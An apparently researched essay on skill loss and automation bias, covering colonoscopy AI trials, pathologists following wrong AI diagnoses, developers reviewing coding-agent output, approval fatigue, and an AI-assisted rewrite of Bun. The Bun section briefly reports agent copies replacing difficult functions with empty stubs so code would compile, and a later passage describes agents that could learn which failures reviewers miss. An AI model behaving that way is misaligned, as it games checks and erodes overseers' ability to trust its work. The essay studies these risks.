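*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to detection when the AI was off. Four Polish centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a randomised trial in cancer screening. The equipment automatically switched it on for some dates and off for others. The study covers patients who came for diagnostic colonoscopies, which followed the same schedule.

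The researchers compared roughly three months before AI detection was introduced with three months after, between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction so that doctors had time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. At the earlier rate, they would have found an adenoma or cancer in about 39 more of the later patients.

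After adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The odds are the number of colonoscopies that found an adenoma divided by the number that did not. A ratio of 0.69 means the odds fell by 31%. That would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to roughly 21.5%, so the adjustment hardly changed the result.

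It is less clear whether any patients came to harm. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a serious effect, but the measurable decline was in the detection of ordinary adenomas.

### Had the doctors lost a skill?

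Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The doctors also kept practising without AI, performing 648 diagnostic colonoscopies that way in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. The pilots who lost track of their position in the NASA study, by contrast, had stopped practising navigation by beacon altogether.

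The date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors couldn't have saved it for their hardest cases. This makes it fair to compare patients examined with and without AI in the second period, but it doesn't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones. Between the two periods, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

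Osmani thought this heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the extra diagnostic patients at least partly replaced screening patients, so the doctors' total workload probably rose less than the figures suggest. A little evidence also suggests that tiredness doesn't reduce unaided detection much. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas at about the same rate early in the day (39.4%) as later (40.9%). With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9%, perhaps because doctors grew tired of the alerts. The analysis compared times of day, though, so its results may not apply to a busy winter.

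Patient mix is a more serious problem. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this should have raised the detection rate, but age matters more than sex. The researchers adjusted for age using only two bands, split at 60. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully account for differences between waiting-list patients and the others.

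Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced, although this difference could be chance. AI usually adds several points to the detection rate, so the lack of an increase suggests that something else lowered detection both with and without AI. The patients could have been different, or doctors could have searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

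Randomised trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI, often by the same doctors. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, these trials exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it in the same months, but still 3.1 points below the rate before AI was introduced.

Budzyń and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors who rely on AI becoming less motivated, focused and responsible without it. This describes a loss of effort more than a loss of ability. The doctors knew when the AI was off, and the researchers had no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether the doctors hurried. The researchers also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a possible polyp might keep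 that habit when the AI is off. The habit could plausibly form within weeks.

The fall also varied widely between centres. The two with the highest starting rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points. The other two started at about 22% and, according to counts in the paper, fell by only 0.8 and 3.8 points. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

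The study had no comparison group of Polish centres that lost the screening programme at the same time but didn't introduce AI, so it is good evidence that detection fell but weak evidence that the AI caused it. Lost skill is one of the less likely explanations, given how much the doctors were still practising.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors were shifting their attention to other parts of the job. With AI detecting polyps, a doctor might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining or on deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish researchers didn't measure where doctors directed their attention.

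In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that including these lesions might well have shown a larger loss, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also said their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better-controlled trials should establish whether the effect is real.

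### Results from Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

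| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did about as well after the AI as before it (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but the data are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

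Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up. The Polish effect could therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill. But the AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' detection while it was on. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they would have had little reliance on it to unlearn.

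A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients from 2021 to 2023. In rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

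An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. It also noted that the study covered one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a modest harm from the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study had found more large adenomas and cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the AI's boxes might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Because these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, the researchers thought it more likely that the two groups of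 patients differed in some way the study hadn't measured.

They are probably right that a box around a small polyp wouldn't make many doctors overlook a 2-centimetre tumour. But if the matching left one group with twice as many cancers, it may have left other differences too. This makes the comparison between rooms less reliable, including where it favours the AI. The finding that unaided detection didn't decline over time depends less on the matching.

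### Following wrong advice

The Polish doctors received no AI advice on days without AI, so they can't have been following wrong advice on those days. Automation bias is therefore a separate problem, which researchers can study in a single session by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic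 reasoning.

These physicians hadn't had time to lose any skill during the trial, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group started out much weaker. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

A crossover trial of pathologists diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples separates the two better because it compares diagnoses made with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses made with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers did not plant these errors. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

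When the AI was wrong, pathologists also gave a wrong diagnosis in 93 of 120 cases (78%), but 81 of those diagnoses had been wrong without AI too, so 78% is not the rate at which they deferred to it. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 can have been right without AI, so pathologists changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one at least three times in ten. This is a high rate, although the numbers are small and some pathologists might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

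The 81 shared errors are a problem for oversight even if no pathologist deferred to the AI. The pathologists and the AI tended to fail on the same samples, so a pathologist's agreement was poor evidence that the AI was right. The AI still did far more good than harm in this trial, helping pathologists correct a wrong diagnosis 477 times.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of pathologists, found that wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent but seemed to make the consequences worse.

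One remedy is to have the AI withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in a randomised study of treatment decisions. Clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, and they did worse when they saw inaccurate predictions. Withholding those predictions undid much of the harm, but it also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment. Some may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance, which would be the form of automation bias in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

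### Experienced doctors and trainees

In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call never acquiring a skill "never-skilling", and learning a faulty skill that looks like real learning "mis-skilling". The Polish result is evidence only about experienced doctors, because all 19 had long since finished their training. The editorial on the Japanese study wrongly says that detection in Poland fell especially among less experienced doctors.

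Most of the evidence on trainees concerns what they can do while the AI is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials and finds that AI helps them detect adenomas. This is good for their patients, but it doesn't show whether the trainees are learning to find adenomas without AI.

AI may teach doctors to spot polyps. A doctor who misses a polyp in an ordinary colonoscopy usually never finds out, whereas a trainee using AI may see a box appear around it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so ordinary differences in talent could account for the result.

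The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway found many more polyps with AI, but showed no clear lasting improvement after it was removed. Their detection rate was 31.9% before AI and 36.3% after its removal, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for the kinds of patients they saw. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so a real change would have been easy to miss.

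An unchanged detection rate is also less reassuring in a trainee than in an expert, because a trainee might have been expected to improve in the 17 months or so between the first and last phases. However, these doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies each, and Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after 300. Neither they nor the Japanese researchers, who excluded novices, tested people learning from the beginning.

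Some evidence from other kinds of diagnosis is more worrying. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students given no explanation, and students' confidence stopped matching how often they were right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than other clinicians do. This would be expected of people who don't yet have their own opinion to defend, but a single-session experiment can't show whether they fail to develop one over years of training. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that programmers who had used an AI assistant for a task understood the task less well afterwards, though that test was also short.

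Both letters about the Polish study recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a habit of relying on the AI's boxes, unaided practice may do little unless doctors also see their unaided results. Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling.

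## Programmers, compilers and AI coding agents

Most programmers can't read the instructions their computers carry out, and hardly anyone considers this a problem. A processor runs machine code, a series of numbers that encode instructions such as fetching a value from memory or adding two values. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote these instructions themselves, often using a short name for each one. Today they write in languages such as C or Rust, and a program called a compiler translates their work into machine code. Almost the entire profession has given up a skill without much harm, and some developers expect the same to happen with reading code now that AI can write it.

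### Why programmers can ignore machine code

John Backus and his team at IBM released the first Fortran compiler in 1957. Scientists and engineers could write a formula in something close to ordinary algebra, and the compiler turned it into machine code for the IBM 704. Many programmers doubted this could work well. Computer time was expensive, earlier attempts at more convenient notation had made programs run several times slower, and experts had tricks that seemed too clever for a machine. Backus later wrote that programmers had come to see themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. His team put much of its effort into making the compiled programs fast. According to Backus, a survey of 26 IBM 704 sites a year after the release found that more than half used Fortran for most of their problems.

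Anyone could easily settle doubts about speed by timing a compiled program against a handwritten one. It was harder to know whether programmers could safely stop reading machine code. They mostly could, partly because a programming language's definition sets out what each kind of statement must do. If the compiled program does something else, the compiler is wrong, and nobody has to guess what the programmer intended. The same source code, compiler and settings also normally produce a program that behaves the same way, so when one person finds a fault, the compiler's maintainers can reproduce it and fix it for everybody.

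Popular compilers are also tested extensively. Their developers keep large collections of test programs, and everyone who compiles a program is in effect running another test. Compiler writers, chip designers and security researchers still read machine code as part of their jobs, and the rest of the profession relies on them. Programming has avoided the loss of experienced people that Bainbridge feared because this small group works with machine code all the time.

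Programmers who use a compiler aren't supervising it, since they still decide step by step what the program should do. Nobody asks them to approve the machine code, so there is no approval that others could mistake for a check.

### When the hidden layer causes trouble

Compilers make mistakes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, because a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. This gave them an independent check that didn't require reading machine code. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced a wrong program without warning. Most programmers rarely run into such faults, since random programs look very different from the ones people write.

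Programmers can also misunderstand what a compiler is allowed to do. In 2009, security researchers pointed out that part of the Linux operating system used a memory address before checking whether it was empty. The C language standard doesn't define what happens when a program uses an empty address, so the compiler treated the address as non-empty and deleted the check as unnecessary. Anyone who read the source code saw a safety check, but the running program didn't have one, so an attacker with an account on the computer could take control of it.

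The compiler had followed the rules, so testing it wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only people who understood both layers could explain it. The Linux developers then set the compiler to keep such checks, which protected thousands of programmers who had never heard of the issue. Most programmers could safely lose their understanding of machine code because other people kept theirs.

### How coding agents differ from compilers

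A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, plans the work, edits files, and runs commands and tests with little direction. It produces source code, which a compiler translates as usual. Some developers would like to stop reading that source code too. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a "complete black box" and let the AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed.

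*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) argues that coding agents are not compilers, because they fill in what the user left unsaid, work in environments that change as they act, and may alter their own tests. Filling in what the user left unsaid is the hardest of these to guard against. Suppose a charity asks an agent to remove duplicates from its mailing list. The agent could write either of these Python programs:

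```python
# Keeps one entry for each name
def remove_duplicates(people):
    return list({name: (name, address) for name, address in people}.values())

# Keeps one entry for each combination of name and address
def remove_duplicates(people):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(people))
```

The charity tries the program on a short list and checks that two people remain:

```python
people = [("Ann Lee", "12 Mill Road"),
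          ("Ann Lee", "12 Mill Road"),
          ("Raj Patel", "3 High Street")]
assert len(remove_duplicates(people)) == 2
```

Both programs pass the test. But if another Ann Lee lives at 40 Park Lane, the program that compares only names deletes one woman's entry, and she stops getting letters. The charity wanted to remove repeated entries for the same person, but that requirement was in neither the request nor the test.

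A compiler would translate either program correctly. The mistake happens when the agent turns the request into a program, a step that programmers with a compiler do themselves. A test with two different Ann Lees would catch it, but someone has to think of that case, and they could then have mentioned it in the request. If the agent also writes the test, the test will probably contain the same wrong assumption.

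A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about a similar problem. If you tell an agent that you're travelling from X to Y and will stop at T for a break, it may write a program with a fixed route through T, when you needed one that lets you set how long to stop.

Coding agents lack most of the properties that let programmers safely use compilers without checking their output. English has no definition that settles what a request means. An agent can give different answers to the same request, and the program it writes may be new and untested by anyone else. But the agent's output is in a well-defined language that people and other software can check. This makes it much easier to oversee than machine code, if people still have the skill and time to read it.

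### Learning a programming library with AI

New programmers may not learn to review code if an AI always writes it for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested this. According to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and ran the study, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

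After a ten-minute warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked, and the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which a reviewer of AI-written code needs to do. Participants without AI had made more errors while they worked, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors helped them learn.

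The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Let it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
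| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and were no slower, which suggests that access to AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But the study randomly assigned only access to the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The groups are also tiny, and the highest-scoring one had only two people.

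This experiment shows that people can finish a task with AI without acquiring the skill they would need to check it. It isn't evidence of deskilling, because participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Anthropic sells coding tools, so a result unfavorable to them is a little more credible.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had access to an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Another group of trials, with 1,222 participants, found that AI help improved people's work while they had it but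 made them perform worse afterwards without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

So how people use AI may matter more than whether they have it, though these comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's. A study by Balepur and colleagues, described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, is closer to a programmer's job. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent.

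### How experienced developers review an agent's work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, most of whom had programmed for at least seven years. These developers exercised much of their control before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must not delete, agreed a plan with it, and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent work and mostly reviewed its code afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers took in these reviews.

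Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, a standard that both mailing list programs would have met. Many also skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. In areas they didn't know, they trusted the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking the lines "looked legit".

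That developer read everything attentively but lacked the skill to judge it, so asking for a more careful review wouldn't have helped. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This is better than no check, but agreement is weak evidence that the work is correct if both agents tend to make the same mistakes, as the pathologists and their AI did on lung samples.

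Developers had sensible reasons for using shortcuts. Agents produce a lot of code, and a developer who asks for one correction may have to review everything again, because the agent sometimes changes other parts too. One developer spent quite a while trying to understand an agent's code just to change a font size. Most developers also reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. They let agents run freely on prototypes. But a developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

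Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the agents' tasks were fairly small. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so review has probably become harder. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named losing their own understanding of the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests, and 20% kept or audited a record of what the agent had done.

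### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of developers' work rather than their survey answers about reviewing. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year.

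The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of the increase. In the researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, adopting and using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The typical pull request also got bigger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

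| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, so people were doing more real reviewing. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra work by approving roughly twice as many without comment.

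He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing reviews may never have caught much, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same problems. But these measures wouldn't detect faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in three years. Developers also learn how the code works by reviewing it, and the researchers didn't measure how much of that understanding the company lost.

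The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects. Developers gained much less when they worked on older code. The study shows that an organisation can cut human review substantially without immediate trouble, which is roughly what Bainbridge would have predicted.

### Approving actions without reading them

Developers also have to approve agents' actions while the agents work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they're approving. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%,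 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic points out, and a careful reader would approve those too. The rate doesn't show whether people stop the dangerous ones, which is what matters.

Hyrax, a software site, reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after handling 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline over time.

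This comes close to a direct measurement of verification capacity, and the testers did very badly. Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. They may not have been reading the commands even then, or may not have recognised the danger. Testers might also take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used its comparison of manual review with the classifier to justify making the classifier the default, but a gap this wide would be hard to produce through presentation alone.

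Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they read plans and have opinions about them, though they may only be changing their minds about what they want. A plan describes the work at a level the user understands, before anything has happened, so users have a better chance of judging it meaningfully than a request to run one command among hundreds. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

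### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can follow, so people fall back on quick judgements. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose skills they no longer practise, and people still learning may never develop them.

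Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight might make the agents worse. Companies often train AI models on signals of what users approve. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so a model trained on their approvals may learn to produce more such summaries, which would make later users even less likely to look closely. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss. This feedback loop is plausible, but they call it a potential one and don't show it happening in a particular system.

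They answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives you something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks you to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but reply that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much, and that better software won't give a tired person a break.

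The last objection is that AI systems will become reliable enough not to need human overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws and safety rules require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't solve the problem if the people expressing them no longer judge carefully.

Compilers are harder to reconcile with Mitchell and colleagues' argument than search engines are. Programmers lost the ability to check the code that compilers produce, most of them permanently, and it rarely mattered. Losing a skill is harmful only if people still need it and nothing else does the job. Mitchell and colleagues can fairly answer that coding agents lack the defined behavior, repeatability and shared testing that made the loss safe with compilers. But their argument then depends on how well something else can check the agent, as well as on what happens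 to the person supervising it.

The evidence for a lasting decline is also weaker than their slogan suggests. The test with dangerous commands supports the idea that attention fades within a session, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim about people who are still learning. But none of these studies tracked how well experienced developers review code over several years. The interviews with 17 developers show that they take shortcuts, not that they have become less capable. Passi also worked on both papers, so the two aren't fully independent. Experienced doctors in Norway detected polyps about as well after a period of using AI as they did before it.

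Their recommendations don't depend on settling this. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, regularly do some work without AI, take enforced breaks, and not personally benefit from approving the result. They also suggest that managers stop rewarding sheer output. Employers could measure how well reviewers can verify an agent's work by planting known errors in it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results to judge staff performance.

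### Translating Bun with one engineer in charge

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), an account of a project at Anthropic, is the best evidence that one person can oversee far more code than they could read. Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. He had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He merged the result into the main version of Bun 11 days after the first attempt. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

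The translation added just over a million lines of code. Reading it all at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 35 days. Sumner instead spent most of his time designing and correcting the process. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in Zig, and the resulting guide became the standard for the whole project. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

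When the process went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Within two minutes of starting on all the files, the copies were interfering with each other's work through the version control system. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, which would have compiled but done nothing. He noticed such problems because he was reading the output as it arrived.

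Bun's existing tests did much of the checking that he couldn't do himself. His team had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. People had built them up over years in response to real problems, before the translation existed, so the model hadn't shaped them to fit its own code. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he made sure they were really running. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

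The old program also removed most of the ambiguity from the request. When it was unclear what the Rust version should do, the answer was usually whatever the Zig version did. This made the job much more like a compiler's than most work people give to coding agents. Someone asking for a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and usually has only the tests that they or the agent write that day.

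Even these tests missed some regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and then broke. Sumner reports 19 known regressions and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, which checks that something is true while a program runs. Bun's Zig code had put a necessary step inside an assertion, where it always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished product, along with anything inside it. The feature therefore worked in the version developers use for testing but broke in some cases in the version people install. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have thought they matched.

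In another case, the translation left a temporary number in place of the real one. This reduced the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests used that many filenames.

The AI reviewers found serious mistakes in code that compiled without errors. They saw only the proposed changes, not the coding agent's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept faulty justifications for the code. But they were copies of the same model and may have missed the same mistakes, so they were less independent than the tests or the Rust compiler.

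Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, and he chose which mistakes to describe. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version number for Bun that the public release hadn't reached. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the Rust version, but doesn't show how many faults remain. Sumner was cautious about remaining faults too, and didn't treat merging the code as a decision to release it. Afterwards the team ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, on 100 billion generated inputs. This led to about 15 more fixes, and people reviewed each one.

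He did fairly well by the standard of meaningful judgement. He had independent evidence about whether the program worked, and he could correct it before most users received it. But he was judging the program as a whole, and couldn't tell from that whether a particular line was right. He could also read the parts he chose to inspect, because he had written the original version of Bun himself in a year without AI, after translating part of another program by hand. He says anyone who understands the old Zig code will understand the Rust code. That's reassuring for the present team, but new developers won't have learned either version by writing it.

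## Australia's Robodebt scheme and laws that require human review

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The government compared welfare and tax records by computer and demanded money from people it had supposedly overpaid. Many of them owed nothing, because the calculation relied on a false assumption about when they had earned their income. Some staff saw the problem almost at once but could not stop the scheme. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

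### What compliance officers did before 2015

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. People who worked while on benefits had to declare those earnings to Centrelink, the welfare service run by the Department of Human Services. For years the department had compared their declarations with the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office.

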